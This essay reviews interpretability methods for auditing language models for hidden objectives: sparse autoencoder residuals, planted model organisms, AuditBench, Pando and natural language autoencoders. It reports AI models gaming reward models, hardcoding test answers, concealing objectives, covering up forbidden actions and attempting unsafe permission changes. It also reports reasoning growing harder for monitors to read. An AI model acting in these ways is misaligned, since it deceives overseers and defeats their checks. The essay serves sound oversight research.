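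The medical dictionaries also recovered more of the prediction loss, and they contained specific entries such as "infectious mononucleosis". The remaining residual was smaller and more purely nonlinear. This fits the proposal by Engels and colleagues that much of the residual's linear part consists of features the dictionary had no room for. But O'Neill and colleagues closed part of the gap only for medicine. An auditor with a medical dictionary would still have to worry about everything the model does outside medicine, and she could not train a dictionary for every subject unless she knew what the subjects were.

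In October 2026 Goodfire, an American interpretability company, published a more radical proposal, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on individual neurons too early. The evidence for polysemanticity included a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. In his view, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts have a central concept with offshoots. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

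If he is right, an auditor could study the network's own parts without a dictionary, so there would be no dictionary residual. His preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, are given below, as reported by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*. The unit is a neuron pole, meaning one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation.

| What the neuron pole does | Estimated share |
|---|---|
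| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Cammarata's own 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of neurons. The blogger thezvi warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the later 90%. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 307,200 neurons. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but there is more doubt about what counts as one meaning.

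Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata is too generous on this point, IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he doubts that studying neurons one at a time could guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might serve a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. An auditor could label both neurons correctly and still miss what they do together.

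Goodfire followed the essay in November 2026 with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues claim that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. To test sparsity, they kept only the most active neurons on each piece of text and set the others to zero. Their model was a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks. Keeping only 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen subnetworks raised the loss by 2.9%, although they did not remove any neurons from one subnetwork that is always on.

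*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply on LessWrong, tested whether this holds for other models by applying the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each piece of text rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The post has had little scrutiny. If it is right, explaining a single step of a larger model's computation takes more work, even though the step involves a smaller share of the model's neurons.

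Even the optimistic estimate leaves an auditor with many unexplained parts. If only 2% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were not understood, that would be about 6,000 neurons, and current models are far larger.

### Features that come from the tool

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotions the people felt. Standard analysis found areas of its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance. An auditor who tests each of the 65,536 entries in a dictionary like Wu and Che's at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 3,300 to pass even if none has any effect.

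In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has a similar problem, with deeper causes. They gave BERT, an older language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict the sentiment from the activations better than chance. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and a method can find that information even if the network hasn't learned to use it.

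The same thing happens with SAEs. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which SAEs recovered apparently interpretable features from language models with random weights. One possible reason is that text already has many sparse, overlapping patterns, which a random network largely preserves. Some features in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but average label scores can't show which ones.

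Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same model with the same data, differing only in their random starting values, learned substantially different sets of features. O'Neill and colleagues take this to mean that an SAE's dictionary of features is partly an artefact of training.

Méloux and colleagues trace such problems to non-identifiability. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if different values of it always imply different probability distributions for the data. Explanations of a network are often not identifiable. In the three-number example, features A and B together gave (2, 3, 4), but a dictionary with an entry pointing towards (2, 3, 4) would reproduce the same numbers with a single feature. That activation alone doesn't determine which dictionary is right, though more activations or an intervention might.

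Interventions have limits of their own, because a large network often has several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour. Researchers sometimes remove a component that matters and see no change because another component takes over. Méloux and colleagues also cite exhaustive studies of toy networks in which several incompatible explanations fitted the same behaviour.

As a minimum, they propose running the same method on a copy of the network with random weights and trusting only findings that stand out from the copy's. For classifiers like the one in the BERT experiment, this check eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the apparent effects. Méloux and colleagues call the check a very low bar.

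Their critique is mainly about explanations that look good but are wrong, so it applies to both labelled and unlabelled features, though more directly to labelled ones. If an auditor can't make sense of entry 40,000, the model may be doing something strange there, or the SAE may have split the activation awkwardly. Training a second SAE from different starting values would give her some evidence. A direction that turns up again probably reflects something in the activations, but one that doesn't may still be real, because two dictionaries can each find different parts of what is there.

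An effect measured by intervention depends less on which SAE dictionary is used. Subtracting the direction of feature 14325 changes how Gemma 2 2B distributes probability, regardless of how another SAE would decompose the same layer. Another SAE could, however, attribute this effect to several features instead of one.

### Why Anthropic stopped aiming at full understanding

Anthropic's interpretability team was among the main advocates of understanding the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Its historical focus was a long-term programme to do this by splitting networks into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. It now puts more effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18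 months, and into studying what models do at different levels of abstraction.

One reason Lindsey gives is that people may become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings make it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

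Another reason is that models have misbehaved, and somebody has to investigate why. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to do so. They can sometimes find out without explaining the whole network.

These reasons concern urgency and don't show that full understanding is impossible. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, which Smith and seven colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding whole networks, though he calls his strongest version of that hope highly speculative. An auditor who puts a model on hold today until its developer has explained everything in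 it can't expect the hold to end soon.

### What a blanket rule would do

A rule that rejected any model with an unexplained feature would reject every large language model, on Cammarata's figures as well as on those of Engels and colleagues. Its verdict would be the same before the audit as after it. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a sign appears in models with a flaw than in models without it, shows why:

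odds of a flaw after seeing the sign = likelihood ratio × odds before

Suppose 2% of models have a serious flaw, and unexplained features appear in all of those and in 99% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so finding an unexplained feature would raise the auditor's estimate of the probability that the model is flawed from 2% to about 2.02%.

Someone might accept this and still defend the rule by arguing that nobody should release a model of this kind until people understand it. That position is coherent, but it is a case for a moratorium on large language models, and its supporters would have to defend it by weighing the technology's dangers against its benefits. An audit of one model would add almost nothing to that argument.

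A more moderate rule might reject models whose unexplained share exceeds some limit. This could at least distinguish between models, but the developer could lower the share without changing the model, for instance by letting the SAE use more features at once or by measuring the share on easier text. A limit on unlabelled features would be even easier to meet, since automatic methods will write plausible labels even for a random network. The auditor would have to choose the dictionary, the text and the labelling standard in advance, and would also need evidence that flawed models have a larger unexplained share than sound ones.

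Unexplained features may still be dangerous, because the likelihood ratio compares flawed models with sound ones and so can't detect a danger that all models share. Hill could not have found the danger at the nickel refinery by comparing the men in the chemical processes only with one another, since all of them were exposed. He needed the national death rates to see that the exposure was killing them. Auditors have no population of fully understood language models to use as a similar baseline.

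The models that attacked real systems also had the usual large amount unexplained when their developers deployed them. Lindsey does not claim that unexplained features caused the attacks, and the measurements of residuals do not show that they did. But the attacks do rule out the argument that unexplained internals must be harmless because every model has them.

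## Are unexplained features evidence of a hidden objective?

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues and does not disclose. Every large language model has unexplained features, so finding one is almost no evidence of such a goal. An auditor needs a narrower sign, for instance a strong feature that comparable models lack. She also needs to know how often that sign appears in models with a hidden objective and how often it appears in models without one. Bayes' rule combines these two rates with the estimate she had before she looked:

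P(H | S) / P(not H | S) = [P(S | H) / P(S | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

H is the hypothesis that the model has a hidden objective, and S is the sign. The term in the first square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate.

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 models have a hidden objective, and 90 of those 100 show the sign. If 30% of the 9,900 ordinary models also show it, there are 2,970 false alarms, and the probability that a model with the sign has a hidden objective is 90 in 3,060, or about 3%. If only 1% of ordinary models show it, there are 99 false alarms, and the probability is 90 in 189, or about 48%.

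When hidden objectives are rare, raising the hit rate helps much less than lowering the false-positive rate. If the sign appeared in all 100 of the flawed models and in 30% of the ordinary ones, the probability that a model with the sign is flawed would rise only from 2.9% to 3.3%.

Most experiments have measured the hit rate instead. Researchers build model organisms, which are models they train to have a known flaw, and check whether an audit finds it.

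### Features outside a reference panel

Wu and Che tested something close to the advice to beware the blank spots in the map. In their shared dictionary, a single list of feature strengths, z, has to reconstruct the activations of four reference models. To audit a fifth model, they ran the same text through all five and fitted a linear map, D, that predicts the fifth model's activation, x, from z. The residual is whatever the map misses:

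r = x − Dz

Since z comes only from the four reference models, r contains the information about the fifth model that a linear formula could not recover from the reference models' features. Wu and Che's second SAE splits r into features.

They did this with Mistral and Qwen in turn, each time leaving the audited model out of the panel. They planted three objectives in each model, one at a time, by adding a small set of trained weights. One version promoted a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, another argued for Ptolemy's epicycles, and a third advocated for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Each version pursued its objective on relevant prompts but not on harmless control prompts.

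Wu and Che collected residuals while the models answered both kinds of prompt and ranked the features by how much more active they were in the answers that showed the objective. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds for each model, and a feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six sets of runs. For the dessert brand, the passages that activated the top features included the phrase "Consider Lunaria Mousse".

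Wu and Che also tried two standard tools on Mistral: an SAE trained on the altered model alone, and a crosscoder, which is a dictionary trained on two models together to compare them. The highest-ranked feature related to the objective came 12th on average with the SAE and 9th with the crosscoder. Wu and Che count both tools as failures, which seems a little harsh because the top features from all three methods separated the two kinds of answer about equally well. An auditor who read the top twenty features instead of only the first would often have found the objective with any of the three. However, the atlas needed far less new training for each audited model.

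Subtracting the features also suppressed the objective, as expected. Wu and Che combined the directions of the six top features and subtracted the result at every step while the model wrote its answer. Averaged over both models and all three objectives, the share of relevant answers that expressed the objective fell from 100% to 58.8% at strength 14, 5% at strength 15 and zero at strength 16. Subtracting the same directions only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at strength 64. Wu and Che warn that these interventions can make the answers generic. Their control prompts don't rule this out, because they checked the control answers only for the objective, which was absent even without the intervention.

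This is good evidence that the method can locate the mechanism behind a behaviour the auditor has already seen, but much weaker evidence that it can detect whether a hidden objective exists, because the ranking relied on answers that openly displayed one. The method would also return a top feature if an auditor ran it on an unaltered model with two sets of prompts, because every ranking puts something first.

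### The political features in Qwen

Wu and Che ran the method on unaltered versions of Mistral and Qwen, and the result shows what a false alarm might look like. They used 96 answers on political topics and 96 on neutral institutional ones.

The panel reconstructed Qwen's activations poorly. When Wu and Che replaced the activations with the panel's reconstruction, Qwen's predictions shifted about seven times as much as when Qwen was itself a member of a panel. The reconstruction left 73% of the variance unexplained, compared with 53% when Qwen was a member. The features that the panel could not account for included a political cluster covering emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and arguments that put law and order ahead of individual rights.

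The cluster affected Qwen's answers. On one set of prompts, chosen because Qwen always refused them, suppressing the cluster cut refusals from 100% to 64%. On another set, where Qwen always framed social issues in terms of law and order, suppressing it cut that framing to 42%. Answers to a hundred control prompts on subjects such as mathematics and cooking were essentially unchanged.

An auditor who treated features outside the reference panel as a sign of a hidden objective would have flagged Qwen, a Chinese model, for differing from four models trained in the West. Wu and Che describe the finding as relative to the panel and the prompts, and say that a panel with models of closer origin might have accounted for the same cluster. The slant may still be a fault that an auditor should report. But the experiment gives no evidence that Qwen was concealing it, and anyone could have observed the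 refusals by asking the questions.

Mistral fitted its panel better but still had political features outside it, for instance on denying protest permits in the name of public order. The residual SAEs returned 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen. Both unaltered models therefore had features outside the panel, as did every model with a planted objective. Two models are far too few to estimate a rate, but in these results the mere presence of such features has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

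The method can also miss a harmful mechanism if all four reference models share it, because the dictionary learns it as normal and it doesn't appear in the residual. Wu and Che suggest giving unfamiliar features high priority for review without treating them as unsafe in themselves, which seems sensible because the false-positive rate is unknown.

### Do internal tools find more than questions do?

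An auditor can also question the model, which takes less work and doesn't require access to its activations. A feature is therefore useful in an audit only if she can learn something from it that she would not learn by questioning the model.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a blind test in which teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) explains that the model was trained with a reward model, a system that scores answers during training, and that the reward model had flaws it could exploit. The hidden objective was to score well with the reward model, and the model was also trained not to reveal this. *AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), SAEs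 were one of several techniques used, and inspecting active features helped to identify the objective. The test shows that people can find a hidden objective partly by looking inside a model. However, because the teams combined techniques, their success does not show how much the features added, and all four teams studied the same flawed model.

*AuditBench* replaced the human teams with an automated investigator so that its researchers could repeat the audit many times. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, giving 56 models. The investigator, a version of Claude, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses,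 and the audit counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's side of the chat, from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the model's own answers, from a helper model | 51.6% |
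| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use activations, but tools that do helped with some models. Where the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents describing it and used the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Where they used the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with the same tools than with chat alone.

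SAEs helped little on any type of model overall, but they made a large difference in one case. On one model, the investigator identified opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With the SAE it succeeded in 8, because active features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the tools without internal access succeeded in 15 runs each.

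In another case, the investigator had the evidence but didn't use it. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. The SAE showed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

In both of these cases, as with Lunaria Mousse, the useful features were ones that somebody could label, and the auditor could then ask about the subject of the label. None of these experiments found that a feature's lack of a label helped to reveal a hidden objective, so they don't give an auditor a reason to distrust entry 40,000 just because nobody understands it.

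Chatting with a model is a fair comparison only if the experimenter controls what the model will reveal about itself. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 720 small models, does this by training each model to follow a hidden decision rule. A model might receive ten facts about a car and answer whether to buy it based on one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned no explanation, and others learned to give a confident explanation based on entirely different facts. An automated auditor saw ten questions with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and then predicted the model's answers to new questions.

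Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's answer to a new question X, D is the record of earlier questions and answers, V is any explanation the model gave, and W is the tool's output. The term I measures how much information W adds about Y for someone who already has X, D and V. If that information is 0.005 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), the tool can improve the best possible accuracy in predicting Y by at most five percentage points. A tool adds nothing if its output only repeats what the auditor could learn by asking the model.

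The table gives the share of new answers that the auditor predicted correctly. Each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| What the auditor had besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
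| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| A search over possible decision rules, with no language model | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Relevance patching, which estimates how strongly each fact in the question affects the model's answer, was the best internal method. It worked better than asking the model to explain itself when the explanation was false or missing, but worse when the explanation was truthful. SAE features did not help in any of these three conditions. Neither did the logit lens, which converts an activation midway through the model into the words it would favour, or circuit tracing, which follows influences from component to component.

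The reason appears to be that these methods mostly pick up what the question contains. An SAE feature for colour can be active because the question mentions a colour, whether or not colour affects the decision. Zhong and colleagues tested whether each method's scores could distinguish the facts that mattered from those that did not. Relevance patching did this fairly well, while the SAE scores did no better than chance.

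The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the internal methods in general. A simple program that searched for decision rules consistent with the ten answers came within about three percentage points of relevance patching, and almost matched it when the explanations were false. However, the program was given the form of the rule, an advantage that an auditor of a real model would not have.

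Pando's models are small and their rules are artificial, so its figures are weak evidence of how often an auditor would find a goal in a frontier model. Zhong and colleagues argue that failure in such a favourable setting is still a bad sign for harder ones. That is reasonable only if planted flaws are at least as easy to find as natural ones.

### Are planted flaws easier to find?

There is good reason to think unexplained features are evidence of a hidden objective, because training a behaviour into a model can leave traces of it in the model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms, which are models trained to have a planted behaviour. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through each one and through the model it came from, and averaged the difference between the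 two sets of activations at the first five positions in the text. The average difference often revealed the planted behaviour, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained to love cats, the words closest to the difference included "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers strengthened the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer included cats.

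An automated auditor given these results and five exchanges with the models identified the broad subject of the planted training in 91% of the organisms. An auditor that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with fifty exchanges.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. Every document in the planted training concerns the same subject, so the model can improve its predictions by constantly representing that subject. To test this, they replaced the model's activation along the telltale direction with the original model's value. Predictions got worse on the planted documents in all three models and better on unrelated text in two of them. Training on a broad mixture of conversations, as developers ordinarily do, left little or no detectable trace.

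If the traces come from crude planting, they should fade when the planting is more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 small organisms, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They planted each quirk by up to seven methods and adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk displayed it at similar rates. Any remaining difference in how easy a quirk was to find had to come mostly from the planting method.

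In the most realistic method, the researchers worked the quirk into the data that one open model's developers had originally used for a late stage of its training. Organisms made this way were usually among the hardest to read, and those that learned a quirk by imitating another organism's answers were also hard. The researchers measured this with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time across all the directly trained organisms, but only 10.8% of the time for those made by the most realistic method and 16.3% for the imitators. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

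Minder and colleagues proposed mixing unrelated text into the training, and found that even one part unrelated text to ten parts planted text greatly weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues did not confirm this remedy. They used equal parts, and in eight comparisons with the oracles, the quirk became harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that planting a flaw in a model can damage the model generally, and that this damage can make the flaw harder to read. Pando's released models had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original model's. One of them produced nothing when asked to explain a decision. Questioning such a model puts an auditor at a disadvantage compared with questioning a working product,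 so Pando may understate the value of questioning a model.

Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. The models whose general ability recovered most tended to become easier to audit with the logit lens. Among 19 of the organisms with the cake, food and submarine quirks, the logit lens again worked better on those that stayed closest to the original model. But in a further set of medical models, the pattern depended on which bias had been planted. Models that answered medical questions more accurately revealed more about a racial bias, whereas models that kept more conversational skill revealed less about a gender bias. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that realism itself makes a flaw easier or harder to find.

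On balance, I would expect a natural hidden objective to be harder to find than most planted ones...

 though nobody can say by how much. The most realistic planting methods usually gave the lowest hit rates, and the logit lens is the main exception. A low hit rate also weakens the comfort that an auditor can take from finding nothing. If a tool detected only 16% of hidden objectives and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower her estimate from 1% to about 0.84%.

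Many of the better results also depended on comparing a model with an earlier version or a closely related one. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural counterpart, and that the tools often did poorly without one.

### False alarms on ordinary models

None of these results shows how often an investigator would wrongly report a hidden objective in an ordinary model. In *AuditBench*, all 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the investigator always made ten guesses. The scoring therefore did not penalise an investigator for reporting a planted behaviour in every model, as long as one of its guesses was right. Every model in *Pando* also had a hidden rule.

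A few findings give indirect evidence about the missing false-alarm rate. Minder and colleagues found only weak traces after ordinary chat training, which suggests that their method might raise few false alarms, but they did not report how often their automated auditor would have flagged such a model. Szablewski and colleagues checked for accidental matches by scoring the results from each group of model organisms against the other groups' quirks. With activation oracles, a model with the food quirk almost never looked like one with the submarine quirk. This shows that the oracles rarely suggest one particular wrong answer, but an auditor of an unknown model has a harder problem, because any suspicious answer could mislead her.

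*AuditBench* reports that models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and that the investigator wasted time on these false leads. An auditor who strengthened a feature in an ordinary model could likewise obtain a false confession and believe it.

Measuring the false-positive rate would require a blind test that mixes altered and unaltered models and lets the auditor answer "nothing found". The test would have to be large, because even if ten unaltered models produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. In the invented example, a sign with that false-positive rate would raise the probability of a hidden objective from 1% to only about 3.4%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need to test about 300 unaltered models with no false alarms. These could not all be variants of the same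 model, since variants would tend to share whatever caused or prevented a false alarm.

She would also have to decide which models count as ordinary. Nobody has certified that any large model is free of hidden objectives, and *AuditBench* acknowledges that its original model may have had quirks before the researchers planted any. An alarm on an unaltered model could therefore point to a real hidden objective. She could only tell by investigating, and a model or developer that conceals an objective could distort both the hit rate and the investigation's result.

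Until someone runs such a test, an auditor can roughly check a suspicious feature by running the same procedure on several comparable models. If the feature appears in most of them, it is weak evidence against the model she is auditing. If it appears only in that model, she has found a difference that needs an explanation, as Wu and Che did with Qwen, but she still cannot reliably estimate the probability that it reflects a hidden objective.

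## How can an auditor find out what an unexplained feature does?

To explain a strong feature that comparable models lack, an auditor can check whether it is an artifact of her dictionary, collect the texts that activate it, test rival labels on new texts, change its strength while the model runs, and look for its source in the training data. The steps test different things, so a feature can pass one and fail another.

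### Checking a second dictionary

The auditor trains a second SAE on the same layer from different random starting values, then looks in its dictionary for an entry that points in nearly the same direction as her feature. She can measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Feature B in the three-number example had the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the second dictionary contains (0, 0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

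Chance often produces a match that good among lists of three numbers, but almost never among lists of 4,096. The best match among 65,536 random lists of that length would be only about 0.07. However, dictionary entries are not random, because they cluster in the parts of the space that activations occupy. The auditor should therefore compare her feature's best match with the best matches of other features in the first dictionary.

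Even a good match doesn't show that the model uses the feature. If there is no match, the second SAE may have split the feature into several entries. The auditor can check this by running the second SAE on texts that activate the feature and noting which entries also become active.

The second SAE may also have been trained on the wrong text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the model with a hidden goal of pleasing its reward model. Its developers had used invented documents to teach it about reward-model flaws. An SAE trained only on general text had a feature for putting chocolate in recipes, one of the habits the model expected the reward model to favour, but no feature for the idea of reward-model flaws. Two SAEs trained on the same general text could easily share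 that gap.

### Collecting the texts

The auditor next runs many texts through the model and keeps the passages that activate the feature. She should include passages that activate it moderately as well as those that activate it most strongly, because the strongest examples may all come from one narrow kind of text. If the model will work as an agent that runs commands and edits files, she also needs records of it doing so.

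Anthropic did something similar while training Claude Mythos Preview. It chose features related to concerns such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged a session when a feature's peak strength was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. An automated process then grouped the flagged sessions and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Staff read the most worrying of the remaining groups. In one session, the model had to delete files but lacked a deletion tool because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it planned this.

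This sorting is necessary because a feature can be active when a model does something, reads about it or objects to it. In another session, a "policy violation" feature was active when Claude Mythos Preview tried to write a dangerous permission setting into a script, and again when the model acknowledged that a safety filter had rightly blocked the attempt. An auditor can get ideas for labels from the texts, but she can't tell from them alone whether the feature encourages violations or helps the model recognise them.

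### Testing rival labels

A label based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly can miss what those examples have in common. One feature in a Gemma 2 model was labeled "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) found that it activated mainly on informal French.

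They found this with an automated agent that proposes several labels for a feature and tries to disprove them. For each label, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not, and runs them through the model. It then ranks the labels on seven measures. Four rely on a language model's judgement, and one of these, for instance, tests whether it can use the label to predict which texts activate the feature. Another compares the label with the texts in meaning, and the last two measure how much more active the feature is on the texts that should activate it than on the others. The agent looks at where the labels did worst, revises them and repeats the test.

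Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran up to four rounds of revision and recorded whether the original label or a revised one finished first.

| Model that wrote the labels | Features tested | Original label best | Revised label best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because four revised labels competed against one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would still rank first 80% of the time by chance. A fairer test would choose one revised label and compare it with the original on new texts. The French example is more persuasive because all four revised labels mentioned French and ranked above the original.

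Even there the winning label was "Informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts", which leaves open whether technology matters at all. An auditor could find out with three new texts, for which the rival labels make these predictions:

| New text | "Troubleshooting" | "Informal French" | "Informal French about troubleshooting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal French about a broken router | Active | Active | Active |
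| Informal French about a recipe | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Informal English about a broken router | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

The first text fits all three labels, so it doesn't help the auditor choose between them. The other two texts distinguish all three. In practice, the auditor would want many texts of each kind.

Sometimes no label scores clearly higher than the others. For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" scored almost the same, and the agent flagged the feature as having more than one meaning. The feature might instead have a single meaning that none of the agent's labels captured.

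A label that passes can still describe something that often accompanies what the feature responds to, rather than the thing itself. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that scoring a label by how well it predicts activity can't distinguish the two, so a successful label may fail on a new kind of text. None of the agent's seven measures covers what the feature causes. The agent can run an intervention, but by default it doesn't use the result to rank labels.

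### Natural language autoencoders

If the activating texts seem to have nothing in common, the auditor may run out of labels to test. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced another source of ideas for labels, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two language models trained together to turn an activation into English and back.

The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation, and the activation itself takes the place of one word in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes a few short passages of text. The reconstructor is a second copy, cut off after the layer that produced the activation. It reads only the description, and a fitted formula converts its own final activation into a guess at the original. Training tries to minimise

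average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, V(h) is the verbalizer's description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. The double bars stand for length, so the formula is the squared distance between the original and the guess.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward when its description helps the reconstructor guess the activation more closely. Because untrained copies produced nonsense, both models first learn from summaries Claude wrote of ordinary texts. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the style of those summaries. After this initial training, the reconstructions explain about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 60 to 80% with full training.

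The verbalizer receives the whole activation, so it might describe something that an SAE leaves in the residual, but it doesn't isolate individual features. To investigate one, the auditor would have to read descriptions from many places where the feature is active and look for a theme that is missing where the feature is inactive.

### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

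The training formula does not reward true descriptions. A verbalizer could write "dog" whenever a text is about cats and "cat" whenever it is about dogs. A reconstructor trained alongside it would adapt to the swap and could rebuild the activations perfectly from the false descriptions. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without being accurate about what the activation does.

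Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, came close to building such a verbalizer. They trained one natural language autoencoder (NLA) on Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and another that started from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. The normal NLA's reconstructions explained 70% of the variance, and the other's explained 68%. Claude compared the finished descriptions with the original texts and rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims as true, against 0.7% of the other's.

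One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose starting descriptions contained only the final paragraph, which covers that word, still explained 67% of the variance. Zhang and Turner used a small model and few documents, and Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. They report that 64% of its claims about themes were true, as were 28% of those about named people and things and 24% of those about details, although it explained only 61% of the variance.

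More training may not reduce unsupported claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text did not support, or contradicted, more than three quarters of the claims each NLA made. When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs themselves, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. The descriptions also became more informative, in that another language model given only the description answered questions about details of the text, such as who lent a book to whom, more accurately.

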